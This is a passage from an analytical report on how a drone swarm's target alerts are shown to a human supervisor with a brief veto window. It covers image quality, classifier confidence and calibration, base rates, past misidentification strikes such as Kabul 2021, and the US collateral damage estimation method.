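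The video has to be live to show a surrender, or a school bus pulling up behind the truck, after the alert appears. A looped recording would miss both and still look current. Even a three-second clip takes longer to watch than the supervisor has. The best compromise is probably a sharp still followed by live video.

Thermal cameras record heat instead of reflected light. They work in the dark, cope better than ordinary cameras with fog, and can make a warm person stand out against cool ground, but they don't show the colour of paint or clothing. In the 2003 tank experiment, observers needed 11.5 cycles with thermal images and 7.5 with visible ones. A 2008 comparison using small boats found the opposite, so neither camera is better for everything.

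Colour can help an operator recognise civilians, and a thermal image does not show it. CNA (2018), a US research organisation that analyses military operations, describes an attack in Uruzgan, Afghanistan, in February 2010. A Predator drone had watched a group of vehicles for about three and a half hours before helicopters fired on them. The pilots stopped when they saw people running away in brightly coloured clothes of a kind that Afghan women wear, but by then the attack had caused 23 civilian casualties.

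People can see a colour and still misinterpret it, though. Near Basra in 2003, two American pilots noticed something orange on a convoy and wondered whether it was the panel that friendly vehicles carry to prevent such attacks. Their controller said there were no friendly forces nearby. According to CNA, the pilots then decided that the orange objects were rockets, which they had been expecting to find. They attacked, killing one British soldier and wounding four.

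A swarm's advantage over a single aircraft is that a second drone may already be viewing the target from another side. Sjaardema and colleagues cite a study of aircraft in which correct identifications varied by as much as 60 per cent with the angle of view. A side view of the truck could show the mount, and a rear view could show whether the tubes are open at the end. But the supervisor has time for only about eleven fixations, which allows five or six per picture if the alert shows two pictures, and two or three if it shows four. Designers would do better to show the two most different angles than every drone's view.

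### The box and the label

Most classifiers can draw a box around an object and print its category beside it. The box saves the supervisor from searching, which helps when the picture is small and time is short, but it also draws the supervisor's eye first. In studies from the 1960s, people looking at pictures without boxes found targets in the middle sooner than those near the edge, and searched likely places repeatedly while ignoring others. A box around a truck in the centre would probably make people at the edge even easier to miss.

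A supervisor who reads "rocket launcher" asks only whether the tubes could be launch tubes, instead of what they are, and plumbing pipes can easily look like launch tubes. The pilots near Basra replaced the question in a similar way with no software involved. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, notes that an interface mediates a remote operator's sensory connection with the machine, and lists over-trust among the risks of working with autonomous systems. The supervisor can't walk round the truck as someone standing by the road could, and has only the picture and the software's text on it to judge by.

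A designer can reduce the effect easily. Thin corner marks point to the truck as well as a thick rectangle does and cover fewer pixels. A label such as "light truck, long tubes on back" would describe what the camera recorded and leave the conclusion open.

### Eight hours over Kabul

Much more time and video do not necessarily solve the problem. On 29 August 2021, during the evacuation of Kabul, the US military watched a white Toyota Corolla for eight hours and then destroyed it with a missile, killing ten civilians, seven of them children.

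U.S. Central Command (2021), which oversaw the operation, described it in detail at a press briefing. Three days before the strike, ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, had killed 13 American troops and more than 100 civilians in an attack at the airport. Intelligence reports warned of another attack, and several mentioned a white Corolla. As many as six Reaper drones were watching a compound that the military linked to ISIS-K when a white Corolla arrived at 8:52 a.m.

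The team followed the car across the city. They saw men collect a bag, unload bags and jugs, and later fill the boot with what the team took to be explosives. At 4:51 p.m. the car backed into a courtyard about three kilometres from the airport, the closest it had come all day. A man walked up to it, and the team took him for an accomplice. The missile struck at 4:53. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an aid organisation. Michigan Public's *Reports* (2021) summarised newspaper investigations indicating that he had been carrying water.

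The Air Force Inspector General's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) attributed the mistaken assessment mainly to how people interpreted the intelligence and the movements of the car and its occupants. It blamed errors in carrying out the strike, breakdowns in communication, and confirmation bias (the tendency to read new evidence as support for existing beliefs). It found no violation of law.

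Part of the failure was that nobody noticed a child on the screen. CBS News reported that video from two minutes before the launch showed the child in the courtyard. The strike team had counted two adult men, but when they reviewed the footage later, they found a few partly hidden figures moving about. A sharper or wider picture might have helped, as might another person whose only job was to look for bystanders.

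No picture could have corrected the other mistake. A man loading jugs of water into a car looks much like a man loading jugs of explosives. Eight hours of scenes that fit both explanations should have left the team about as sure as they were at the start. But General Kenneth McKenzie, who led Central Command, said that watchers "begin to build probabilities" over the day. Even the explosion seemed to prove them right, because the fireball was larger than the missile alone should have caused. Investigators later concluded that a propane tank behind the car had probably ignited.

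McKenzie said the strike was not rushed, but also that the team had been under extreme time pressure and could not establish a "pattern of life", the military's term for what normally happens in a place or in someone's day. Both statements can be true, because a team can watch a car for eight hours without learning what an aid worker normally does on a Sunday.

The general who led the Air Force investigation warned against drawing wider lessons from a strike he called "very unique". Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* disagreed, arguing that the strike raised basic questions about how the military selects targets. The comparison with a swarm is imperfect because no classifier had labelled the Corolla, and the team feared an imminent attack, while a supervisor looking at a truck in a rural district may not.

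CNA attributes about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification. In one case, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. In Ramadi, Iraq, in 2015, American forces watched a man drag an "unknown heavy object" into a fighting position and struck the building. The New York Times reported that a military review later found the object was a child. A more detailed image might have let viewers recognise the sickles and the child, but even the sharpest image could not have shown them the purpose of Ahmadi's trip.

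### Which picture would show the pipes

The truck falls between those cases. Some features that distinguish it from a launcher are visible, but only in certain pictures. Assuming the invented camera and a launcher with the 24-centimetre mount, the options compare roughly as follows.

| Picture in the alert | Pipes or launcher? | Crew laying the water main nearby? |
|---|---|---|
| Still from 1 km, no zoom | No, the mount would fill one pixel | Only as specks |
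| Tight crop from 200 m, straight down | Unlikely, because the tubes would hide the mount | Outside the crop |
| Tenfold zoom from 1 km, from the side | Probably, given time to look | Only if very close to the truck |
| Thermal still from 200 m | Unlikely, unless a launcher had just fired and was still hot | Yes, if inside the frame |
| Wide live video from 200 m | Unlikely | Yes, if the supervisor looks away from the truck |

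The zoomed side view is the best single choice for catching this error. The best pair adds the wide live video, which might show the trench and spare pipes beside the road. A supervisor could take in the side view within two seconds if it opened on the load instead of the whole vehicle. That would leave little time for the video, so the alert would have to come while the drone was still circling.

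Even then the answer could be wrong, because a tarpaulin would hide the mount, and armed groups have built launchers out of ordinary pipe. Seeing loose pipes strapped flat with no mount beneath them is a strong reason to veto. If the picture is too poor to show whether there is a mount, it gives the supervisor no evidence in favour of the attack, but the countdown continues anyway.

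## The confidence score

A supervisor who can't tell from the picture whether the tubes are pipes will probably look next at the confidence score, which is 0.92 in the truck example. The chance that the truck is a lawful target could be far lower than 92 per cent, even if the classifier works as well as it did in testing.

### How a classifier arrives at 0.92

Most current classifiers are neural networks, programs that learn to sort images from large numbers of labelled examples. The network produces a raw number for each category it knows, and a larger number means a closer match. Many classifiers then turn the raw numbers into scores with a formula known as softmax:

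score = e^(raw number for the category) ÷ sum of e^(raw number) over all categories

where e is about 2.718. Suppose the swarm's classifier knows only three categories, and the truck gets 5.0 for "rocket launcher", 2.4 for "civilian truck" and 0.5 for "car". Raising e to those powers gives about 148.4, 11.0 and 1.6, which add up to roughly 161. Dividing each by the total gives scores of 0.92, 0.07 and 0.01.

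Like probabilities, these scores lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. But the formula doesn't ensure that they match how often the classifier is right, as *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) explains. In that paper's example, the network's scores were too close to 0 and 1.

Softmax also uses only the differences between the raw numbers, not how well the truck matches any category. If all three numbers were 10 lower, the truck would be a poor match for every category, but the launcher score would still be 0.92. The score means that the truck looks more like a launcher than like anything else on the list. Some detectors score each category separately, so an object can score low on all of them. But they still learn from a fixed list, and an unfamiliar object may resemble something on it closely enough to score high.

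Even an accurate score would indicate only how likely the object is to be a launcher. A score of 0.92 does not reflect whether the launcher is a burnt-out wreck, whether its crew is surrendering, or whether a strike on it would endanger too many civilians.

For software that also has to find the object, a "correct" answer usually requires putting the box in the right place. The standard test divides the area where the predicted and true boxes overlap by the total area they cover, and often requires at least 0.5. *Correctness Metric Matters* (Zhang and Su, 2026) shows that this test suits tiny targets in infrared drone images badly. If a person fills a box of 4 by 12 pixels, a prediction that is off by two pixels sideways and one vertically gets 0.30 and counts as an error, although the box is plainly on the person. Of the detections that failed the test with no other person in contention,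 84 per cent passed an alternative test based on distance. A supervisor doesn't care about two pixels, so it matters which definition of correctness the engineers used when they tuned the score.

### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. Of all the answers it gives with a score near 0.8, about 80 per cent should be correct. To check this, engineers run the classifier on test images whose contents they know, group its answers into bins by score, and compare the average score in each bin with the share of right answers. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

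ECE = Σ (nᵢ ÷ n) × |aᵢ − cᵢ|

Here n is the total number of answers, nᵢ is the number in bin i, aᵢ is the share of answers in that bin that are right, and cᵢ is the average confidence score of all answers in the bin. Perfect calibration gives an ECE of zero. An invented test with 1,000 answers illustrates the calculation.

| Average score in bin | Answers | Share right | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
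|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 500 | 53% | 0.02 | 0.010 |
| 0.75 | 300 | 74% | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| 0.92 | 200 | 80% | 0.12 | 0.024 |

The ECE of 0.037 averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over all scores. If the swarm sends alerts only for scores above 0.9, every alert comes from the bottom row, where one answer in five is wrong rather than the one in twelve that the scores imply. An army buying such a system should ask for the gap in that range instead of the ECE.

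A low expected calibration error (ECE) does not show that a classifier is useful. If half the test trucks are launchers, a program that gives every truck a score of 0.5 has an ECE of zero, but its scores don't distinguish launchers from other trucks.

The measure also normally covers only objects the software has detected. Detectors do not explicitly estimate their uncertainty about areas outside their detections, according to *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025). If the software misses a child beside the truck, no score on the alert goes down.

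### What 0.92 means where launchers are rare

Even if the classifier passes this check, and 0.92 means 92 per cent on the test images, that figure still depends on how many of the test trucks were launchers. The mix can vary greatly between test collections. Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*, used two public collections of radar images of ships. Among the three types of ship they studied, tankers made up 30 per cent of one collection and 2 per cent of the other.

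Suppose half the test trucks were launchers. Among test trucks that scored 0.92, there were then 92 launchers for every 8 civilian trucks, or odds of 11.5 to 1. Because the test had equal numbers of both, that score is 11.5 times as common among launchers as among civilian trucks. The classifier contributes this ratio. Multiplying it by the base-rate odds that any truck in the district is a launcher gives the odds that this truck is one.

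| Trucks in the district that are launchers | Odds before the score | Odds after a score of 0.92 | Chance that this truck is a launcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 to 1 | 11.5 to 1 | 92% |
| 1 in 10 | 1 to 9 | 1.28 to 1 | 56% |
| 1 in 50 | 1 to 49 | 0.23 to 1 | 19% |
| 1 in 200 | 1 to 199 | 0.06 to 1 | 5% |

The last row is less surprising when you count the trucks. If 10 of 2,000 trucks are launchers, and 23 per cent of launchers and 2 per cent of civilian trucks score about 0.92, then about two launchers and 40 civilian trucks get that score. The classifier rarely gives a civilian truck such a high score, but civilian trucks far outnumber launchers.

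The calculation assumes that every truck is either a launcher or civilian. It also assumes that the base rate describes the trucks the swarm actually examines, which may not be typical of the district, and that a score of 0.92 is as common here as it was in the test, both among launchers and among civilian trucks. If the test included hardly any trucks with pipes on the back, the ratio of 11.5 is too high for this one. Finally, the calculation assumes that the classifier scores each truck once. If several drones score each truck a total of 50 times and the swarm sends an alert as soon as one score is high enough, more civilian trucks will trigger alerts by chance.

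Nobody knows the base rate in a war zone, but a display that shows the raw 0.92 still uses one, the rate in the test images. A rough local estimate would usually be better. That estimate can change quickly, since a reliable report of a launcher on this road this morning might raise it from one in 200 to one in ten. Such reports can also mislead. The team in Kabul had intelligence about a white Corolla and followed the wrong one.

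Raising the threshold helps less than it seems to. Where one truck in 200 is a launcher, a 90 per cent chance that a flagged truck is one requires odds of 9 to 1, so the ratio has to be about 1,800 and the score at least 0.9994. Engineers would need many thousands of test images that score that high to find out whether the classifier errs only once in 1,800 answers.

The supervisor can't fully make up for a low base rate by looking at the picture. The classifier used the same pixels, so if the tubes look like launch tubes to both, their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent reports.

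### Why scores stay high on unfamiliar scenes

The odds calculation assumed that the classifier performs in the district as it did in testing. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), which examines how detectors perform in new settings, notes that calibration often fails when the scene changes. Scores may become too high or too low, by amounts that vary with category, object size and region.

The ground around a target can alone shift its score. Zhang and Su cut out people who stood out poorly from their surroundings in infrared images that drones took from 60 to 130 metres up, and pasted them, pixel for pixel, into images with stronger contrast. The detector's confidence rose by 0.15 on average. Moving people the other way lowered it by 0.11. Both figures allow for the effect of pasting, but they come from only 44 and 36 cases. A shift of 0.15 would raise a score of 0.77 to 0.92 without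 any change in the target.

*FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) explains that a detector may ignore an object that isn't on the classifier's list, or confidently give it a label from the list. The supervisor gets an alert, and so a chance to veto, only when the software labels the object.

Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, tested how classifiers handle close lookalikes of the categories they know. They trained classifiers on half the categories in a collection of bird photographs and half in a collection of aircraft photographs, then tested them on the remaining categories. The system could reject an image as unknown if its score fell below a cut-off. Among unknown images that scored 0.9 or more, it still accepted 44 per cent of the birds and 87 per cent of the aircraft.

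The better network accepted more of the high-scoring unknown aircraft than a weaker one, which had accepted only 48 per cent but was also much worse at recognising known aircraft. Chen and colleagues' method checks whether an image is close enough to stored examples of the proposed category. It cut the acceptance rates to 20 per cent for unknown birds and 7 per cent for unknown aircraft, but it also rejected 41 per cent of known birds and 70 per cent of known aircraft. A swarm with such a check would not engage many real launchers.

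These were ordinary photographs rather than aerial ones, but a civilian truck with pipes is the same sort of lookalike. An enemy can also make lookalikes to draw fire, for instance by mounting drainpipes on a truck. None of these experiments tested disguised vehicles, so they don't measure how often a decoy would work.

Good average accuracy can hide a complete failure on one category. When Awais and colleagues tested a network on a different collection of ships from the one it was trained on, it was right 64 per cent of the time. It recognised nearly every cargo ship but no tankers or fishing vessels. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar danger for weapons, in which a targeting model trained in forests misidentifies vehicles in a desert. The white pickups in the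 Swarm Forge trial would be a real case if, as the defence official explained, the software had fallen back on earlier training.

With newer detectors that search for whatever the user describes in words, the confidence score also depends on the wording. *Does Your VFM Speak Plant?* (2026), a study of plant images, reports that the same object may score 0.78 with one description and 0.15 with another. If a swarm used such a detector, the 0.92 would partly depend on how someone had phrased "rocket launcher" before the swarm launched.

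Some detectors stay well calibrated in bad weather. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) tested detectors for self-driving cars, and the ECE of one common family, which finds and labels objects in a single step, stayed within 0.03 even in bad weather. The calibration of other designs drifted more. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an experiment in which engineers improved a detector's calibration in fog, although the fog still made it worse at locating objects. So scores can stay well calibrated while performance falls, which is what a supervisor would want. But ECE is an average, and the invented test above shows how much miscalibration an ECE of about 0.03 can hide at the top of the scale.

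Engineers can correct overconfident scores by dividing all the raw numbers by a constant before applying softmax. Dividing the truck's numbers by two lowers its launcher score from 0.92 to 0.73. To choose the constant, they need images with known answers. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out that these are often missing when a network moves to a new setting, and proposes estimating the network's accuracy there without them. A swarm entering a district for the first time has no such images from there, and will get them only if somebody later finds out what the trucks were.

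### Flagging unfamiliar input

Alternatively, separate software could warn the supervisor when an image is unlike anything in the training data. Methods for detecting such images are less mature for images taken from above than for ordinary photographs. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025), a review, found that this kind of detection had received relatively little attention in remote sensing, and Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RS-OOD*, judged existing methods poorly suited to remote sensing.

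In the ship experiment, Awais and colleagues left one type of ship out of training and then tested whether various measures of doubt could identify it. They did this for three types in each of the two collections. A result of 50 per cent is no better than chance. With softmax scores, even the best of six networks fell below 50 per cent in three of the six cases, meaning unknown ships tended to score higher than known ones in those cases. Measuring each image's distance from the typical training examples worked better, but the best results still ranged from 48 to 88 per cent.

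In the study closest to a swarm's task, US Navy and Air Force researchers trained networks to recognise ten types of military vehicle in simulated radar images with added noise (Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues, 2025, *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*). They set a flag to go off for about 1 per cent of familiar images, then tested four of the networks on less familiar ones.

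| Images | Flagged as unfamiliar | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with noise as in training | 1–2% | 94–96% |
| Simulated, without the noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Real, from a similar angle | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Real, from a steeper angle (114 images, two vehicle types) | 82–96% | 26–81% |

The flag caught every photograph of a household object and every image of pure noise, but for vehicles it was a poor guide to accuracy. It appeared on most of the clean simulated images, which the networks classified very well, and on far fewer of the real ones, which they classified less well. On the steep views, the network with the most flags was also the most accurate. Rainey and colleagues conclude that this kind of flag can't replace a measure of performance.

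A flag is still useful, though. For the real images from a similar angle, the paper's figures imply that a flag was about 1.6 to 2 times as common on wrong answers as on right ones. At the upper end of that range, in the district where one truck in ten is a launcher, a flag on the truck alert would lower the chance that the truck is a launcher from 56 to 39 per cent, which is a good reason to send the drone round again.

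### Ways to show doubt

A designer can put the classifier's uncertainty on the alert in several forms.

| Display | On the truck alert | What it adds | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 0.92 | Small differences between alerts | The local base rate |
| Verbal band | High | Little, if every alert is "high" | Differences within the band |
| Runner-up category | Or civilian truck | A rival explanation to check | Anything not on the classifier's list |
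| Record in similar conditions | Right 7 of 12 times here | Local errors and the local base rate | Anything unusual about this truck |
| Unfamiliar-input flag | Unfamiliar image | A reason to distrust the score | Which part of the image is unfamiliar |

If only scores above 0.9 trigger an alert, the label "high" is as uninformative as "all checks passed", because every alert would carry it. The number itself varies, and small differences matter more than they appear to. If the score was calibrated on data in which half the trucks were launchers, but only one truck in ten is a launcher where the swarm is operating, a score of 0.92 means a 56 per cent chance that the truck is a launcher, and 0.98 means an 84 per cent chance.

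The runner-up takes less than a second to read, and it gives the supervisor two possibilities to compare with the picture instead of one to confirm. It is useful even when its score is low, as in the truck example, where the runner-up is correct with a score of 0.07.

A record of past results, if it exists, is the most informative line. It reflects how rare launchers are in the district, so nobody has to calculate odds. But seven right answers out of twelve are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about a third to four fifths, and the record will be biased if people later check only the targets that are easy to reach. On the first day in a new district, the record will be blank, and the display should show it as blank instead of using a record from somewhere else.

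Sources differ on when to show doubt. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness* (2025), a small study of military displays, found that people were most aware of the situation when labels kept the probabilities visible without hovering. A presentation from NDIA, a US defence industry association, relays a guideline that displays should show cues about trust only when a user's trust needs correcting. An alert can do both by always showing the confidence score in small type and adding a conspicuous warning only for unfamiliar input.

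### Whether people make use of it

In a 2024 study in the journal *Cognitive Research*, Tatasciore and colleagues tested the effect of showing confidence information. Their 131 students each assigned uninhabited vehicles to 200 missions, with up to 25 seconds per choice and advice from a program that was right 75 per cent of the time. For 67 students, the screen also showed whether the program was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They learned beforehand that these labels meant a 90 or 60 per cent chance that the advice was right, and the figures were accurate. The other 64 did not see the labels. All 131 students did half the missions with a plain display and half with a more transparent one that showed how the program had scored each vehicle.

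The confidence line made no significant overall difference to anything the researchers measured. With the plain display, students accepted 85 per cent of the correct advice without the line and 87 per cent with it, and rejected 72 per cent of the wrong advice either way. The transparent display raised acceptance of correct advice to 91 per cent, but students still rejected only 73 per cent of the wrong advice, with or without the line.

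The confidence line did affect how willing the students were to agree with the program, but it didn't make them better at telling correct advice from wrong advice. Tatasciore and colleagues report that students who saw the line rejected 74 per cent of the program's wrong advice when it was "somewhat" confident. When it was "highly" confident, they rejected only 64 per cent, accepted more of the correct advice, and made their correct decisions 1.7 seconds faster.

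The fall from 74 to 64 per cent in the share of wrong advice that students rejected is a warning, because a veto depends on a person rejecting wrong advice. A swarm that sends only high-scoring alerts would keep its supervisor in the condition where the students caught the fewest errors. The effect may be smaller when every alert is rated "high", because the supervisor sees no "somewhat" ratings to compare with. The 64 per cent also comes from only ten wrong "highly confident" recommendations per student.

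*Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) reports a more encouraging result. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with a program that helped them detect ice on the aircraft and respond to it. Half knew only how reliable the program was overall. The others saw a continually updated display of its confidence, including how that had changed over time. The pilots who saw the display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice, judged the program's accuracy more precisely, and were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. But according to Tatasciore and colleagues, many pilots did the opposite of any low-confidence advice, even though it was sometimes right.

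Much of the disagreement probably comes from what "low confidence" meant in each experiment. In the pilots' experiment, high-confidence advice was right 89 per cent of the time and low-confidence advice only 25 per cent, so rejecting all low-confidence advice was a crude but effective rule. The students' "somewhat confident" advice was still right 60 per cent of the time. A student going by the confidence line alone should have accepted all of it, so the line could help only by prompting students to check more carefully.

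The students also needed less help. Their screens showed everything they needed to check the program, and in training they chose correctly about 83 per cent of the time without help, compared with 75 per cent for the program. The pilots had to fly an aircraft while they decided. Tatasciore and colleagues note that graded warnings have helped in other experiments where people had a second task, perhaps because they had less time to check the advice for themselves. The difference in expertise may also matter, as may the pilots' chance to correct a mistake, which the students lacked.

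Telling people to be careful doesn't seem to be a substitute. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), another experiment with uninhabited vehicles, the screen told participants to take their time and check the display carefully whenever their trust was misplaced, but their accuracy did not improve.

A swarm supervisor with several alerts on the screen is as busy as the pilots were, and has less chance to check the machine's answer than the students had. But the threshold removes the low-confidence advice that made the pilots' display so useful, and nobody can reverse a strike. Designers can still copy the pilots' display by showing how the score changed over time. If the truck scored 0.97 from behind and 0.55 from the side before settling at 0.92, the supervisor has a reason to veto that isn't visible in the final score.

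## The collateral damage estimate

The truck alert also shows the supervisor a forecast of no civilian harm. In the US military, trained analysts make such forecasts using a written method, which they apply by hand or with software. The method deals mostly with weapons, distances and buildings. It starts from a target that somebody else has already identified, so it can't reveal that the truck is carrying pipes.

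### How the US method works

The fullest public account is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction that applies across the US armed forces. This edition is no longer current, as the Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) cites one dated 31 July 2024. The trade publication Defense Daily has described an edition between the two as classified. The school still teaches the same five levels of analysis, so the structure is probably the same, though details may have changed.

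The method asks five questions in order:

1. Has someone positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians, or places that need protection, within range of the weapon's effects?
3. Could a different weapon, or a different way of using it, spare them and still do the job?
4. If not, how many civilian casualties would the attack cause?
5. Would the harm be excessive compared with the military advantage, and does a higher commander have to decide?

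For the second question, the analyst draws a circle around the target. Its radius, the collateral effects radius, combines the reach of the warhead's main effects with the distance by which the weapon may miss. That miss distance has two sources:

total error = √(delivery error² + target location error²)

Each error is a distance that covers 90 per cent of cases. If a drone usually lands within 3 metres of its aiming point, and the aiming point is usually within 4 metres of the truck's true position, the total error is 5 metres. Weapons specialists publish tables of radii that already include the error, so analysts don't have to work it out for each strike.

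The analyst then searches recent imagery and the no-strike list for anything inside the circle. If there is nothing, the estimate is "low" and the analysis stops. Otherwise the analyst moves up a level, which usually means a smaller circle and tighter limits on the weapon.

| Level | Weapon considered | What "low" means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost any conventional weapon in the US inventory | Nothing to protect inside the widest circle |
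| 2 | Guided weapons | Nothing inside the circle for guided weapons |
| 3 | One particular warhead and fuze | Nothing inside that warhead's circle |
| 4 | That warhead, normally exploding underground or inside the target building | No other building inside its blast circle |
| 5 | The chosen weapon, with a casualty estimate | Casualties at or below a set limit |

"Low" never means zero risk. At the first three levels, the circle ends where someone standing unprotected on open ground has less than a 10 per cent chance of a serious wound. At level 4, the limit is less than 1 per cent structural damage to nearby buildings.

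Analysts can reduce the danger by delaying the fuze so that the ground absorbs the fragments, moving the aiming point, or taking account of walls that shield a house. They can also recommend a direction of attack, since most fragments fly forwards. This suits a swarm, which can choose which drone attacks and from where. Delaying the fuze is less suitable for a swarm, and under the instruction a moving vehicle does not count as a structure solid enough to contain fragments.

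Level 5 produces the casualty figure:

casualties = (affected floor area ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

The area is in square feet. Each regional command prepares a table of how many people different kinds of building hold by day, by night and during events such as religious holidays. For guided weapons, the casualty factor is 1 for outdoor places inside the circle and for any building that reaches into the inner half of the circle's radius. It is 0.25 for a building that reaches only the outer half.

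Suppose the truck is passing a farmhouse of 1,500 square feet, and the table gives four people per 1,000 square feet by day. If the whole house lies in the outer half, the estimate is 1.5 × 4 × 0.25 = 1.5, which the analyst rounds up to 2. If the truck stops a few metres closer and one corner of the house falls in the inner half, the factor rises from 0.25 to 1 and the estimate becomes 6.

The analyst compares the estimate with a limit in the rules of engagement called the noncombatant and civilian casualty cutoff value. For example, if the estimate is within the limit only at night, the result is "low" and the attack is restricted to night. If the estimate exceeds the limit at all times, the result is "5 High", and the defence secretary or the president must approve the attack unless they have delegated that power. Defense Daily has reported that the cutoff value was removed from US doctrine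 in 2018, so today's limits may take another form.

A swarm's designers would presumably block any attack with a high estimate, because a ten-second window leaves no time to consult the defence secretary. Every alert that reached the supervisor would then be rated "low". Like "all checks passed", that rating wouldn't help the supervisor tell rightful attacks from wrongful ones.

Speed is a problem for the estimate too. When a target appears suddenly, a forward observer or an aircrew can make a quicker "field" estimate, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff call a degraded mode that can increase risk. They want at least one certified analyst among the people who approve such an attack, and in a swarm with a veto, the supervisor may be the only person who does. Qualifying as an analyst takes a course of about 40 hours and a score of at least 80 per cent in each of two exams.

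### What the method leaves out

The casualty tables cover people who are normally in a place. The method leaves out unknown civilians who are passing through, such as drivers and pedestrians, unless someone can predict their presence with reasonable certainty. The crew laying a water main near the truck could easily be left out. A swarm might improve on the written method because its cameras can capture people the tables don't account for, but only if the software detects them and adds them to the estimate.

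The method also excludes secondary explosions, such as the probable propane blast in Kabul, on the grounds that nobody can predict them consistently. But a strike on any target classed as a rocket launcher may also set off its rockets, so the "none" on the truck alert is unreliable even if the label is right.

Some other assumptions are less obvious:

- The weapon works as designed, and its guidance doesn't fail.
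- The ground is rolling and the soil soft. On flat, open terrain the danger can reach significantly further than the tables indicate.
- Debris thrown out by a blast is a significant hazard to civilians, but specialists had not measured its effects when the 2015 edition came out.

A moving target makes it less certain where the explosion will happen. At 10 metres a second, the truck covers 100 metres during the veto window, enough to leave an empty stretch of road and reach the farmhouse. A damage estimate based on the truck's position when the alert appeared could be useless by the time of impact.

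The estimate's largest omission is the risk of misidentifying the target, a leading cause of civilian harm. The 2015 edition reworded the method's first question to make clear that positive identification is not mainly the analyst's job. The analyst confirms that someone has done it and carries on. According to a footnote to that question, most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets. CNA put the share at about half for US operations in Afghanistan.

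The truck alert's estimate of "none" assumes that the truck is a rocket launcher. Where one truck in ten is a launcher, a classifier score of 0.92 leaves a 44 per cent chance that the truck is civilian. If the strike kills the driver, the expected number of civilian deaths is therefore 0.44. Where one truck in 50 is a launcher, the expected number rises to 0.81. The software could calculate this instantly, but it would need a local base rate, and its designers would have to accept that an estimate of civilian harm should include the people in the target.

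### Checking forecasts against results

Armed forces could test their estimates much as engineers test a classifier's calibration, by measuring what share of the strikes forecast to cause no civilian casualties actually harmed civilians. According to Defense Daily's *U.S. Collateral Damage Estimation Process Could Benefit from Real-World Data*, a study for the Joint Staff recommended this kind of validation in 2010, and a follow-up study did so again in 2018.

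The Pentagon told Defense Daily that its process is rigorous and regularly updated using analysis of weapons and strikes, and that it doesn't need statistics on how well its tools perform. Larry Lewis, who co-wrote the 2018 study, disagreed, telling Defense Daily that such statistics are practical, and necessary because predicted and actual harm differ. The estimates may be too high or too low, so better data could let commanders carry out some strikes that the estimates wrongly discourage and stop others that look safer than they are.

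Since 2025 the military has lost some of the means to make this comparison. The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found that the Army had been building a platform to store reports of civilian harm in a standard form, which it planned to start using in October 2025. The Army stopped funding it, and many civilian harm specialists left or moved to other work, although the defence secretary had announced no formal decision on the programme by April 2026. Officials from the Joint Staff and regional commands warned that the cuts made civilian casualties more likely. Turse (2026) reported in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon had also developed an AI assistant to speed up the work.

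The approval steps in the 2015 instruction may also be stricter than current practice. In *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026), more than a dozen current and former national security personnel described a wider loosening of restraints, including a lower level of authorization for lethal force. Some of the civilian-harm programme could return, according to *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (Rose and Allam, 2026).

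Official casualty reports don't show whether collateral damage estimates were accurate. The Defense Department's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026) counts 153 civilians killed and 243 injured in 2025, all in three strikes in Yemen. Its entries for those strikes include no forecasts, so a reader can't tell whether the estimates were wrong or commanders expected the deaths and went ahead. For the strike near Saada, a table in the report lists 68 killed and 47 injured, but the text lists 47 killed and 68 injured.

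### What disappears in a single figure

Under the 2015 instruction, an analyst's result fits on one line, with the level, "low" or "high", the type of weapon, any restrictions and, where necessary, a casualty estimate. An alert might shorten this to a number or a green mark. If the cutoff is ten, a green mark for "low" could stand for an empty field or nine expected casualties.

A single figure also doesn't show how easily the estimate could change. The farmhouse estimate rises from 2 to 6 if the truck stops slightly closer, but a supervisor who sees only the 2 can't know this. The supervisor also can't tell how old the information is. If the imagery is more than 90 days old, the analyst must present the additional risk to the commander. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009) allowed up to 180 days if there was no sign of change. But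 a displaced family can move into a farmhouse overnight without changing how it looks from above.

The number doesn't show who would be harmed, either. It comes from floor area and typical occupancy, so a classroom of children and a workshop of adults can produce the same result. It also doesn't separate deaths from injuries or include the military advantage. A supervisor who doesn't know what destroying the launcher would achieve can't judge whether two casualties would be excessive.

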